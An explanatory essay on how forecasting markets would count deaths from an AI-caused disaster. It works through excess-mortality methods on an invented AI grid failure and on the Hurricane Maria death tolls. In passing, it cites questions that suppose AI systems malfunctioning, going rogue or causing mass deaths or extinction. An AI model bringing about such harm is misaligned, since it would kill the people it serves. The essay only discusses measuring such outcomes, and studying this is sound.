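# Counting the deaths an AI catastrophe causes: what excess mortality and disaster death tolls teach

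## What AI casualty questions ask, and the ways to count a death toll

The deaths from an air crash are usually easy to count because the airline has a passenger list and most victims die at once. Deaths from hurricanes, heatwaves and long power cuts are harder to count. Some victims die weeks later, at home or in hospital, of heart disease or kidney failure, and the doctor who signs the death certificate may not mention the event. Officials and researchers have several methods for counting these deaths, and the results can differ widely. For Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017, published death tolls run from 64 to 4,645.

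The same difficulty affects some forecasting questions about artificial intelligence. Users of Manifold, a prediction market, bet play money on whether AI will kill some number of people by some date. Users of Metaculus submit probabilities, which the site combines into one forecast. Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it as Yes, No or a number, and a resolver who applies them. Much of the argument over these questions is about whether an AI system or the people around it caused the disaster. Even if everybody agrees on the cause, the resolver still needs a number of deaths, and that number depends heavily on the counting method when a disaster kills slowly or through failed services.

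Forecasters also use mass-death questions as evidence about larger risks. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked eight highly skilled generalist forecasters how far the answers to various questions would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths, followed by an ineffectual response, ranked first. The panel was small, but a question that could shift forecasts this much ought to have a toll that two honest resolvers would agree on.

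### A market on 1,000 deaths

Manifold's question *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* is typical. Its creator started from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's broad definition of loss of life, which covers accidental and deliberate death, suicide and extinction "due to the use or misuse of a technology system".

The resolver can declare Yes only if a published document describes one incident, or a clearly linked chain of incidents, in which at least 1,000 people died, and gives the use or misuse of a deployed AI system as a primary cause. The document cannot blame only human error or equipment with no AI in it. The AI must also have been part of the operational chain, for example by steering a vehicle or by issuing a "safe to proceed" that people followed. The document can be an official report from a government, a regulator, a court, an accident investigator or a body such as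 the World Health Organization, or an article in which a major news organisation credibly reports such a finding.

So the resolver uses a death toll that an agency or newspaper has produced by whatever method it prefers. This is probably good enough for a collapsed bridge. But if a coroner's office lists 400 victims and a university team estimates 1,500, the criteria contain no rule for choosing between them. It is also unclear whether a newspaper article about the university's estimate would count as reporting "such a finding". A general provision leaves borderline cases to the good-faith judgment of the question's creator and the site's moderators.

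The market resolves No on 1 January 2036 if nobody has documented a qualifying case by then. Deaths take time to reach official statistics, a lag called the registration delay, and analysts need more time to turn those statistics into an estimate. A disaster in autumn 2035 that indirectly killed 3,000 people could easily have an official toll in the low hundreds by that date.

The market excludes diffuse, long-term effects unless an investigation clearly ties "a specific, countable death toll primarily to that system". The creator gives the example of a recommender system that allegedly worsens mental health. The wording leaves unclear whether a statistical estimate would qualify. An estimate of 1,500 deaths, give or take 400, is somewhat specific, but nobody can name the 1,500 people. "Countable" might mean only that the number is finite, or it might mean that the deaths can be listed individually.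 The second reading would exclude most of the methods that epidemiologists would use for a diffuse harm.

The other provision dates from December 2025, when a trader asked about a large fleet of self-driving cars that were safer than human drivers but occasionally killed people. The creator replied that those deaths would count once they added up to 1,000, if the AI was to blame for them under the other criteria. This reading is generous, since a thousand separate crashes over several years are not obviously "one incident or a clearly linked chain". It also does not subtract the deaths the cars prevent from the deaths they cause. Another commenter thought AI weapons would probably kill more than 1,000 people within ten years, but it is hard to say whether a year of drone strikes is one chain or several hundred incidents.

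### How other questions word it

Metaculus has a pair of questions about AI malfunctions, worded identically except for their thresholds. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion of economic damage, in 2021 dollars, and its companion has a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong that compares such questions, both require the event to "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly". They exclude disasters that a human ordered and those that followed from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. These criteria concern the cause of the event, and the post mentions no rule about how to count the dead.

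Earlier forecasts for the two questions were 75% and 25%. By about October 2025 they had risen to 80% and 40%, according to the related questions listed beside an older one by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*. (The older question, which resolved No in January 2025, tested opinion, because it depended on whether people "widely attributed" a disaster to an AI cyberattack.) Forecasters therefore gave about a 40% chance to an event that would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Some of that probability reflects financial damage rather than deaths. But two death tolls for the same hurricane can differ seventyfold, while the two thresholds differ only tenfold in deaths, so one counting method could put an event below both thresholds and another could put it above both.

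Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* copies a question by the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Forecasters predict how many thousand deaths, or billion dollars of damage, an AI system will cause within a three-day period by 2027. The AI must be the primary cause, which the question's text explains as legal or moral fault. The collapse of a bridge designed by an AI counts if no human reviewed the design, but if an engineer signed off on it, the engineer is at fault. Deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault also count, and they are added together. Around 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or roughly 10,000 every three days, so a fleet responsible for a tenth of today's road deaths would reach 1,000 within the window without any catastrophe.

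The three-day window in "Will cause X thousand deaths … within a 3-day period" could apply either to the AI's actions or to the deaths, which matters for counting indirect deaths. If an AI system disabled a hospital on day one and a patient died as a result on day ten, the death would count only under the first reading. After a long power cut, the two readings could give very different numbers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a threshold at the far end of the scale. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions) and 89 experts. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the threshold for an AI catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, phrased it a little differently in his interview with Rodriguez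 and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, as the likelihood that a risk "would lead to the death of at least 10% of the world's population" in that time.

The difference between these phrasings matters because about 60 million people die in an ordinary year. That makes 300 million over five years, or nearly 4% of humanity. If the threshold is that 10% of humans die of any cause, ordinary deaths account for more than a third of it. If the threshold is that AI leads to the death of 10%, ordinary deaths don't count, and somebody has to separate the 800 million deaths due to AI from the 300 million that would have happened anyway. Karger's phrasing suggests the second reading, which is surely what forecasters had in mind.

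Metaculus's general catastrophe question is based on population. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, it resolves Yes if the human population falls by at least 10% in any period of five years or less, so births offset deaths. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births held steady, the population would fall by 10%, or 800 million, in five years only if about 1.45 billion people died. That is about 1.15 billion more deaths than usual, or about 14% of humanity. Births would presumably not hold steady through such a disaster, but the example shows how many more deaths a 10% fall in population can require than a threshold of 10% of people dying.

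This population test is the closest any of these questions comes to a counting method. The table sets out the five main ones.

| Question | Threshold | Forecast | Rule for counting the dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, AI "blamed" for deaths | 1,000 deaths in a linked chain by the end of 2035 | 73%, after December 2025, on little trading | None; an official or press finding supplies the toll |
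| Metaculus, smaller malfunction | 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 | 80%, about October 2025 | None in the published summary of the criteria |
| Metaculus, larger malfunction | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | 40%, about October 2025 | None in the published summary of the criteria |
| Manifold, Carlini's question | Bands of deaths or damage within three days, by 2027 | 64% on the lowest band (up to 100 deaths or $0.1 billion); 15% on more than 1,000 deaths or $1 billion | None; deaths count if the AI is at fault |
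| Hadshar, persuasion tournament | More than 10% of humans within five years | By 2030: superforecasters 0.01%, AI experts 0.35%. By 2100: 2.13% and 12% (medians, October 2022) | None beyond the share of humanity |

Several questions can be resolved by financial damage instead of deaths, at very different implied rates. Each death counts as $10 million in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* and in the smaller Metaculus question, $200 million in the larger Metaculus question, and $1 million in Carlini's question. Another Manifold market, on a million deaths or $100 billion, comes to $100,000 a death. With a dollar figure per death that low, the damage will probably settle the question long before anyone needs a death toll. In the larger Metaculus question, a disaster could kill 1,000 people and do far less than $200 billion in damage, so the death count would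 decide it.

The gap is sometimes more explicit in smaller markets. Manifold's *Will there be more than 1 year of more than 100 attributable* left the list of deaths and the method for agreeing on them "TBD", and a commenter asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors, spread over months or years, would be enough. Manifold's *If an AI system is responsible for the deaths of >= 5000* has a note that responsibility "involves judgment calls". Manifold's *Will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* has one counting rule, which adds together deadly incidents from different AI systems if they fall within 365 days, but the rule doesn't cover how to find the deaths.

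The problem of counting deaths mostly disappears only near extinction. To resolve *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* by lbiii (2024), which forecasters put at 2%, the resolver needs only a rough count of survivors. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes the question's fine print, which limits it to events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI. This test is counterfactual, and most methods for counting indirect deaths make a similar comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

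### Direct and indirect deaths

A direct death comes from the physical force or agent of the event. Examples are drowning in a flood, burns in an explosion, and infection with a released pathogen. An indirect death comes from the event's consequences, for example when a power failure stops a home ventilator, or when closed roads mean a man with chest pain reaches hospital four hours late. If someone runs a petrol generator indoors during a blackout and dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, that death is indirect, even though the poisoning is quick and easy to diagnose.

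Whether a death is indirect is separate from whether it is delayed. A burn victim's death after six weeks in intensive care is direct but delayed, and so is a death from cancer decades after a dose of radiation. The ventilator patient's death is indirect but may come within the hour. An AI question with a short window would therefore exclude the burn victim and include the ventilator patient.

Whether a death is direct is also a separate question from whether the AI's role is direct, though the two are easy to confuse. The 1,000-death market requires that the AI be "directly involved in the operational chain of events". An AI system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly shuts it down fully meets this requirement, yet nearly all the resulting deaths would be indirect. The criteria don't exclude those deaths, but whether the toll includes them depends on who does the counting and how.

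### Five ways to count

One invented disaster illustrates all the methods. An AI system controls the electricity grid of a region of 2 million people. The AI system fails in January, and the power stays off for four weeks.

**Named cases.** A named-case count is a list of individual deaths that a doctor, coroner or official has linked to the event. Coroners in the region find 60: carbon monoxide poisonings, people who froze, and patients whose equipment stopped. Each entry can be checked, and the list can begin to appear within days. But a death is included only if somebody notices the link. When an 84-year-old with heart failure dies in a cold flat, her death looks much like any other from heart failure, and her certificate will probably give that as the cause. Named-case counts of indirect deaths therefore tend to be too low, and nobody can work out by how much from the list alone.

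**Excess deaths.** Here nobody asks why any particular person died. The analyst takes all deaths in a stated place and period, from every cause, and subtracts the baseline, which is the number to expect had the event not happened:

excess deaths = observed deaths − baseline

The baseline usually comes from earlier periods. The region had 1,330, 1,460, 1,370, 1,420 and 1,420 deaths in the same four weeks of the previous five years, an average of 1,400. This year it has 1,900, so the excess is 500, or 36% above the baseline.

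The observed figure is nearly certain once registration is complete, but the baseline is an estimate of how many people would have died without the event, so the toll is uncertain too. The five earlier totals vary by about 50 either side of their average. Treating them as a random sample of normal years would give the toll an uncertainty interval (the range a study gives around its central estimate, usually at 95%) of roughly 350 to 650. Competent analysts can also get different tolls from the same death certificates, because they may disagree about whether to keep a year with a bad flu season in the baseline, or whether the population is ageing and 1,400 is already too low.

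Registration delay makes early estimates of excess deaths too low. If the authorities have registered only 1,500 of the 1,900 deaths when a journalist first subtracts the expected 1,400, the excess appears to be 100 instead of 500.

Excess deaths are also harder to detect when they are spread over a larger population. If the same 500 extra deaths occur across a country of 20 million, the baseline for the four weeks rises to 14,000. If normal years there vary by the same few per cent, they differ from one another by about 500 deaths anyway, so the disaster can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. A diffuse harm can therefore kill many people without showing up in mortality statistics.

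**Household survey.** Interviewers visit a random sample of homes and ask who lived there before the event and who has died since. Researchers then compare the death rate with a normal one and scale the difference up to the whole population. This works where death registration is slow or has broken down. Suppose the homes in the sample contain 10,000 people, of whom 10 have died during the outage. In a normal January, 7 would have died. Each person in the sample stands for 200 in the region, so the 3 extra deaths in the sample give an estimate of 600 for the region.

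The estimate of 600 dead rests on only 3 excess deaths in the survey. The survey observed 10 deaths, but chance alone could have produced that count if the true expected number were as low as 5 or as high as 18. The same arithmetic turns that range into an interval from about minus 440 to 2,300 deaths. Reporting "600 dead" from this survey would be honest only with the interval beside it. Surveys also miss households where everybody died or moved away, and a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting for those households.

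**Exposure–response model.** This method can estimate a toll before anyone has observed the deaths. Researchers use past events to fit a curve that gives the extra risk of death at each level of exposure, such as days without heating or degrees above a comfortable temperature. They then measure the exposure in the new event and read the extra risk off the curve. Suppose a curve fitted to past outages gives a 25% higher risk of death over four weeks without heating, and 1.2 million people in the region lost heating for that long. That group would normally have 840 deaths in the period. The model therefore estimates 210 extra deaths (25% of 840), for a total of 1,050.

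Epidemiologists often express the same result as an attributable fraction, the share of deaths in an exposed group that would not have occurred then without the exposure. If RR is the relative risk (here 1.25), the fraction is (RR − 1) / RR, or 20%, and 20% of 1,050 is again 210. This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that the curve applies to this region. The curve comes from other people in other outages, perhaps in a milder month or with more help from neighbours. The model also misses deaths from causes the curve leaves out, which in this invented region means everyone who died because of the power cut without having lost their heating.

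**Case panel.** A case panel is a committee, typically of doctors and lawyers, that reviews the file on each death and decides whether the event was a cause. Like a coroner's list, it names individuals. Unlike most death certificates, the files can include the family's account, the medical history and the state of the building, so the panel can count the woman with heart failure in the cold flat. If relatives submit 300 cases, the panel might accept 180. The number accepted depends on how many families apply and on the standard of proof. A panel that requires the outage to be the main cause will accept fewer deaths than one that requires only that it hastened the death. Panels may still be deciding cases years after a forecasting question has closed.

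The five results for one outage are 60, 180, 210, 500 and 600. With a threshold of 100 deaths, the question resolves No on the coroners' list and Yes on the other four, although the survey's interval is too wide to rule out No. The five teams made no arithmetical mistakes, but they measured somewhat different things and missed different deaths. A resolver whose rules specify only "at least 100 deaths" has no principled way to pick among their results. The same problem arose in a real event, the COVID-19 pandemic, when forecasters faced separate questions on reported deaths and on estimates of excess deaths, and the answers were far apart.

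### Net and gross counts

A disaster can also prevent deaths. During a power outage, people drive less and hospitals postpone risky operations. Suppose the outage caused 560 deaths and prevented 60. The gross count, which ignores the deaths prevented, is 560. The net count, deaths caused minus deaths prevented, is 500.

An excess-death estimate is always net, because the observed total already reflects the crashes that did not happen. Recovering the 560 requires a breakdown by cause of death, and even then a fall in one cause may have some other explanation. Named-case counts and case panels are gross, because they examine only people who died and so cannot subtract the deaths an event prevented. Even if every method were perfectly accurate, the two kinds of count would disagree whenever an event both saved and took lives.

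The gross and net counts differ only modestly for most disasters, but for a useful technology they can have opposite signs. If self-driving cars killed 1,000 people over some years on journeys where human drivers would have killed 3,000, the gross count would be 1,000 and the net count minus 2,000. Under the creator's clarification, the 1,000-death market could then resolve Yes. Both counts are correct, and the sensible one to use depends on what the forecast is for. Somebody deciding whether to permit the cars wants the net figure, whereas a court hearing a claim from one victim's family would not count the strangers who survived. A title about whether AI will "be blamed" fits the court's way of counting, so the creator's answer is at least consistent with it. But the market's 73% is not a forecast of how much harm AI will do.

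### Deaths brought forward

Some of the people a disaster kills were already close to death. For example, a disaster in late January might kill a heart patient who would otherwise have died in mid-February. Demographers call this mortality displacement. It raises the number of deaths during the event and lowers it afterwards.

Suppose that in the invented region, deaths over the eight weeks after the power returns total 200 below the baseline. The excess is 500 over the four weeks of the outage, but 300 over the full twelve weeks. Using the same formula and the same data, an analyst who counts all twelve weeks gets an estimate 40% lower than one who stops at four.

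One argument for counting displaced deaths in full is that every killing brings forward a death that would have happened eventually, and a person who smothers a dying patient has still killed someone. An argument for leaving them out is that an event that killed 5,000 people, nearly all of whom would have died within a week or two, has the same toll as one that killed 5,000 schoolchildren, though far less life was lost. To account for this, analysts sometimes report years of life lost, which weights each death by the time the person would otherwise have had. None of the AI questions above uses that measure. Their wording refers only to the number of human deaths, which suggests that a death brought forward by a week counts as one death.

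In practice, though, the choice of period often decides whether displaced deaths count, without anybody arguing for it. A short period includes all of them, while a longer one lets them cancel out but accumulates more of the ordinary variation in mortality. Over a full year the region would normally have about 18,200 deaths. A mild winter could change that by 2%, or 364 deaths, which is enough to hide the 300 that remain. Carlini's three-day window would include every displaced death within it. The tournament's five-year window would leave out nearly all of them if somebody measured the toll by total mortality.

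## Hurricane Maria: 64, 2,975 or 4,645 deaths

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017 and cut off electricity, running water and telephones across the island. Wind and floodwater killed some people outright. Others died over the following months, when patients could not get medicine, dialysis or power for breathing equipment. Nearly all of the dispute over the death toll is about the number of these later deaths.

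Puerto Rico has a working death registry, which recorded 16,608 deaths between September 2017 and February 2018, so the number of deaths from all causes is fairly well known. The tolls differ because of disagreements about how many of those deaths would have happened anyway, and because one toll comes from a survey that bypassed the registry.

### The 64 on the death certificates

The official toll was 64 in early December 2017 and stayed there until the following August. It counted only individually confirmed deaths. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* that the island's Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster-related death, which meant that either the body had to be brought to San Juan or a medical examiner had to travel to it. Rivera and Rolke (2019), in *Modeling Excess Deaths After a Natural Disaster with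 Application to Hurricane Maria*, cite press reports that hundreds of bodies were cremated without a proper examination.

The way doctors filled out death certificates also made the storm's deaths harder to count. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, commissioned by the governor, included interviews with 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. It reports that most physicians had no formal training in filling out a death certificate. After the storm, the registry circulated federal guidelines asking doctors to record circumstances that had contributed to a death. Some doctors thought the box for these was meant for other illnesses. Others did not want to name the hurricane because the judgment seemed subjective or they feared legal liability. Registry staff, who normally handle about 75 deaths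 a day, noticed the surge and went back through the certificates, but few certificates mentioned the storm.

Registration delay cannot explain the low figure. The average time from death to registration rose from 12 days to 17, so nearly all of the autumn's deaths were registered by early 2018, yet the official toll stayed at 64. Sources disagree about which deaths the 64 included. The university's researchers say that the conventions in use allowed only direct deaths, such as those from collapsing buildings, debris and drowning, while Rivera and Rolke say the figure also included indirect deaths. Perhaps a few indirect deaths were counted. Either way, the count omitted most of the deaths the hurricane caused.

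### Thirty-eight deaths in 3,299 households

The government stopped sharing mortality data in December 2017 and refused a request from Kishore and colleagues, most of whom worked at Harvard, so they ran a household survey. Between 17 January and 24 February 2018, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked one adult in each who had lived there in 2017, who had moved, and who had died. Of the 9,522 people in these households, 18 had died before the hurricane and 38 between 20 September and 31 December, which the researchers counted as 102 days.

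The published toll follows from those numbers in a few steps. The 9,504 people alive when the storm hit, observed for 102 days each, amount to 2,656 years of life (9,504 × 102 ÷ 365). Thirty-eight deaths in 2,656 years is an annual rate of 14.3 per 1,000. The official rate for the same part of 2016 was about 8.8 per 1,000, which would have produced 23.4 deaths in the sample. The survey therefore found 14.6 more deaths than expected. Kishore and colleagues scaled this up to a population of about 3.03 million, so each person in the sample stood for 319 on the island:

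14.6 × 319 ≈ 4,645 excess deaths (the exact product uses unrounded figures)

The interval is wide because the survey counted only 38 deaths. If deaths occur independently across households, a count of 38 has a standard error of √38, or about 6.2. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from roughly 26 to 50 deaths. Each death a family reported added 319 to the island's estimated toll, so the margin of about 12 deaths becomes about 3,850. Adding and subtracting that from 4,645 gives almost exactly the published interval of 793 to 8,498. If families had reported 27 deaths instead of 38, the same method would have given a toll of about 1,140.

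According to the paper's text, the researchers applied the rate to the official 2016 population of about 3.4 million, but that would give a toll of about 5,200. The published toll and interval can be reproduced only with 3,030,307, the survey's own estimate of the island's population.

Kishore and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a 50% rise in the death rate. Their survey did find a large rise. Even the lower end of its interval was twelve times the official toll, while the government was withholding data that could have settled the question. But the sample was too small to estimate the size of the rise precisely, and people repeated the central estimate of 4,645 without its interval. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, mention T-shirts, hats and placards at demonstrations bearing the number.

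Besides sampling error, the survey had a bias. It recorded no deaths in one-person households, because no one was left to answer the door. Kishore and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that people living alone died at their 2016 rate, which raised the estimate to 5,740 (1,506 to 9,889).

Another bias may have inflated the toll, if families remembered some earlier deaths as having come after the hurricane. They reported 18 deaths among 9,522 people between 1 January and 19 September, an annual rate of about 2.6 per 1,000, when the official rate would have produced about 60 deaths. They may also have forgotten some earlier deaths. A critic's web page, *Detailed Discussion*, calls it malpractice to have kept this mismatch from readers. It quotes the researchers' reply that they knew about the low rate, used none of the pre-storm data in their estimates, and could bring the rate within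 the range of the 2016 rate by allowing for one-person households and age. Those two adjustments would have to explain a large gap.

The registry offers a better test. The survey's rate implies about 12,100 deaths on the island in the 102 days. The registry recorded 11,375 from September to December, or just under 10,000 without the first 19 days of September. For 4,645 to be right, the registry would have to be missing about 2,000 deaths, and no later study suggests a gap that large. An unlucky sample is a simpler explanation. If the true excess was the 2,098 that the university's researchers later estimated for September to December, the survey should have found about 30 deaths, and it would have found 38 or more by chance about one time in eleven.

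### Subtracting from the registry

Alexis Santos-Lozada of Pennsylvania State University and Jeffrey Howard of the University of Texas at San Antonio used the registry's monthly totals going back to 2010 to estimate the number of deaths in a normal autumn. Their letter, *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths*, appeared in a medical journal on 2 August 2018. HealthDay (2018) reported their result as 1,139 excess deaths through December.

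According to Spagat and van Weezel, Santos-Lozada and Howard counted only the deaths above the upper limit of the range they expected for each month, whereas most analysts count deaths above the middle of the range. Deaths from September to December 2017 exceeded their 2010–16 monthly averages by 555, 563, 257 and 156, a total of 1,531, so using the upper limit probably lowered the toll by about 400. Santos-Lozada and Howard also had to work with counts that were still being updated. When they repeated the calculation on newer data, they got 1,011, as they report in *JAMA Reply*.

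By then the government had its own figure. After the survey appeared, it released more registry data and published an economic recovery plan that put the excess at 1,427 deaths. Spagat and van Weezel complain that the government gave little information on how it calculated this number. The number is, though, close to the simple difference from the average.

### How emigration changes the baseline

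None of these calculations accounted for the many Puerto Ricans who moved to the mainland United States after the storm. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a baseline that still includes the deaths expected among those who left is too high, and the resulting estimate of excess deaths is too low.

The George Washington researchers built two baselines to handle this. They fitted a statistical model to monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017, allowing for age, sex, season and each municipality's level of development, and used it to project expected deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. In the census scenario, they assumed that the population followed its pre-storm trend. In the displacement scenario, they subtracted the people who left after the storm, whose numbers they estimated from flight data and a survey of air travellers. By their estimate, the island's population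 fell about 8%, from 3,327,917 in mid-September to 3,048,173 in mid-February.

Both scenarios start from the same 16,608 observed deaths:

- Census: 16,608 − 15,417 expected = 1,191 excess deaths (interval 836 to 1,544)
- Displacement: 16,608 − 13,633 expected = 2,975 excess deaths (interval 2,658 to 3,290)

The two intervals are far apart. An uncertainty interval of this kind covers the random variation in deaths and the fit of the model, but not the possibility that the assumption about who was on the island is wrong.

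The effect is clearest in the last two months. The registry recorded 5,233 deaths in January and February 2018, compared with 5,209 in the same months of 2017 and 283 more than the 2010–16 average. That total looked ordinary, but the displacement baseline for those months was only 4,356, so the researchers counted 877 excess deaths, nearly 30% of their toll.

The census scenario is surely too low, since Rivera and Rolke found that 145,623 more air passengers left Puerto Rico than arrived between September and January. A good objection to the displacement scenario is that it implies the emigrants would have been 58% more likely to die than the average islander had they stayed. *Derivation of Rate Ratios*, a note on Santos-Lozada's website, calculates this from the two baselines. Removing 241,254 emigrants from the population removed 1,784 expected deaths, or 7.4 per 1,000 emigrants over the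 six months, compared with 4.7 per 1,000 for the whole population. The note's percentages are rough because it divides six months of deaths by the population at the end of the period.

In the survey by Kishore and colleagues, the median age of people who had left their households and not returned was 25, against 50 for those who stayed or died. However, about half of the leavers had moved within Puerto Rico, and elderly and sick people had reasons to leave an island with failing hospitals. If 241,254 emigrants had been away for the whole six months and had the average death rate, expected deaths would have fallen by about 1,130 and the toll would have been roughly 2,300. The true figure seems likely to be between 1,191 and 2,975, and probably nearer the upper end.

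Whichever baseline is right, the toll covers only deaths in Puerto Rico. If a kidney patient flew to Orlando in October and died there in December because their treatment had been interrupted, the death appears in Florida's statistics and in none of these estimates.

### Tracing the gaps between the registry estimates

| Estimate | Period | Population behind the baseline | Toll | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
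| Kishore and colleagues, survey | 20 Sept–31 Dec | 3.03 million | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard | Sept–Dec | No adjustment | 1,139 | 1,006–1,272 |
| Puerto Rico's recovery plan | Not explained | Not explained | 1,427 | None |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Sept–Oct | No adjustment | 910 | 440–1,390 |
| Rivera and Rolke | 20 Sept–31 Dec | As if nobody had left | 1,318 | 1,069–1,568 |
| George Washington University, census | Sept–Feb | As if nobody had left | 1,191 | 836–1,544 |
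| George Washington University, displacement | Sept–Dec | People still on the island | 2,098 | 1,872–2,315 |
| George Washington University, displacement | Sept–Feb | People still on the island | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |

Rivera and Rolke adjusted for emigration when they estimated death rates, but not when they estimated the toll. Using the passenger data, they found that the death rate among people who stayed rose by 52% in the last eleven days of September, 27% in October, 15% in November and 6% in December. For the toll, they compared actual deaths with the number expected if nobody had left. In December the death rate was 6% up and the population about 6% down, so the two nearly cancelled and the month added only 25 deaths. If they had based expected deaths on the population still present, the same percentages would give a toll of very roughly 1,650.

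That accounts for part of the difference between 1,318 and 2,975. The next 450 or so deaths, up to the university's 2,098 for the same autumn, have several likely sources. The university's researchers counted from 1 September, so their period includes Hurricane Irma, which passed near the island two weeks before Maria. Their emigration figures for December were twice as large as Rivera and Rolke's, and their emigrants had the high implied death rate described above. The last 877 deaths come from January and February, when Rivera and Rolke could not detect any effect of the storm. Rivera and Rolke also report that an error in the university's study inflated its toll by more than 300 deaths. The university's researchers say the error affected only those two months. If Rivera and Rolke are right about its size, the widely quoted toll of 2,975 should be below 2,700.

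Spagat and van Weezel mainly wanted to know whether a surplus as large as September's could have arisen by chance. They ran placebo tests, applying their method to months before the hurricane, when the storm could not have caused any excess. From February to August 2017, deaths were all within the predicted range. January's deaths exceeded the top of the range by about 70 for no known reason, which they treat as a small warning that their estimate may be too high. The average prediction error for September and October 2017 was 4.5 times its usual size in earlier years, so the surplus was clearly not due to chance. When they extended the period to December, their estimate of excess deaths rose only from 910 to 920, but the interval widened to between about −40 and 1,870.

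I suspect their baseline is too high after September, though.

 

October 2017 had 563 more deaths than the October average, but their model attributes only 280 of those to the storm. This is probably because the model corrects for the tendency of one high month to follow another, so each month's excess raises the prediction for the next. If about half of an excess carries over, the calculation gives almost exactly their figures of 620 for September and 280 for October. In that case, deaths the storm caused in September raised the number of deaths the model treated as normal in October.

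Later estimates still differ. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 18,510 deaths from 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018, 1,650 more than the 16,860 in the same period a year earlier. Deaths per 100,000 people rose from 501 to 568. Applied to the smaller population after the storm, that increase amounts to about 2,180 deaths, so here too adjusting for population adds several hundred. Deaths from sepsis rose from 409 to 566 and those from diabetes from 1,766 to 1,966, which is consistent with a failure of medical care, while cancer deaths fell by 126. Cowan and colleagues also cite a review of published estimates that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 deaths by early spring 2018, after accounting for emigration.

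### Objections from Trump and the Cato Institute

In September 2018 President Donald Trump denied on Twitter that 3,000 people had died in the hurricanes. He said there had been 6 to 18 deaths when he left Puerto Rico, and that people who died for any reason, such as old age, had been added to the list.

Trump visited Puerto Rico in early October 2017, two weeks after the storm, and the small death toll he remembered was an early count of named cases. Rivera and Rolke estimated 449 excess deaths by 30 September. Trump also claimed that people who died of old age were added to the list of hurricane deaths. The George Washington researchers calculated their toll from total deaths, not from a list of victims. They expected 13,633 people to die of old age and all other causes in those six months without a hurricane, and subtracted that number from the total.

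Deaths in January and February 2018 were above the 2010–16 average, even without adjusting for emigration. A more careful version of the complaint would say that the storm only brought forward the deaths of frail people, but in that case deaths should have dropped below normal afterwards.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued for a toll of about 1,100. It dismissed the household survey as little better than an opinion poll, and said that 15 deaths in a sample of 3,299 could not plausibly become 4,645 for the whole island. The 15 are excess deaths, and the 3,299 are households, which contained 9,522 people. Scaling up from a random sample is legitimate, and Kishore and colleagues published an interval that reflects the uncertainty from so few deaths and includes Cato's 1,100.

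Cato's other objection, that the university described two scenarios but publicised only the one with the larger toll, is stronger. The main results table in the university's report does give only that one, the displacement scenario. Both figures belonged in the headline, because the choice of scenario changes the toll by 1,784 deaths. But the smaller figure assumes that the storm drove nobody off the island, so it is not neutral.

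### A question about 1,000 deaths

Suppose a forecasting site had asked in October 2017 whether Hurricane Maria had killed more than 1,000 people in Puerto Rico, with the official death toll as the source and 31 December as the closing date. The official toll in December was 64, so the question would have resolved No. That same month, the *New York Times* published an estimate of 1,052 excess deaths in the first 42 days after the storm. If the rules had let the resolver accept a major newspaper's finding, as in the Manifold market on 1,000 deaths, the resolver could have justified Yes.

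A closing date in mid-August 2018 would have made the question harder to resolve, and two honest resolvers could have reached opposite answers by reading the word "official" differently. The government's recovery plan contained the number 1,427, which Spagat and van Weezel call an updated official figure. But Carrier Management (2018), an insurance trade publication, reported that the government had declined to update its official count while the university's study was under way. Travel Markets Insider's *Independent report links nearly 3,000 deaths in Puerto Rico to Hurricane Maria*, published on 28 August, still gave 64 as the official toll and mentioned an "unofficial government estimate" about half the size of the university's.

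*Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* records that the governor revised the toll from 64 to 2,975 after the university released its report on 28 August. From that point the question resolves Yes. No later death could have changed the answer, because the closing date had passed eight months earlier. A forecaster who correctly believed in October 2017 that the storm had killed well over 1,000 people would have lost the bet, unless the rules allowed the resolver to wait for revisions. To win, the forecaster had to predict whether and when the government would change its method.

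The revision also replaced a count of named victims with an estimate of excess deaths. In a September 2018 headline, CNN asked why officials had produced only 57 names. If the question had required more than 1,000 identified victims, it would still have resolved No.

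## COVID-19: reported deaths, excess deaths and questions resolved on each

Governments reported 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO) for 2020 and 2021. An estimated 14.83 million more people died in those two years than would have died without the pandemic, according to *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022). The uncertainty interval is 13.23 to 16.58 million, so even the lower end is more than twice the reported toll.

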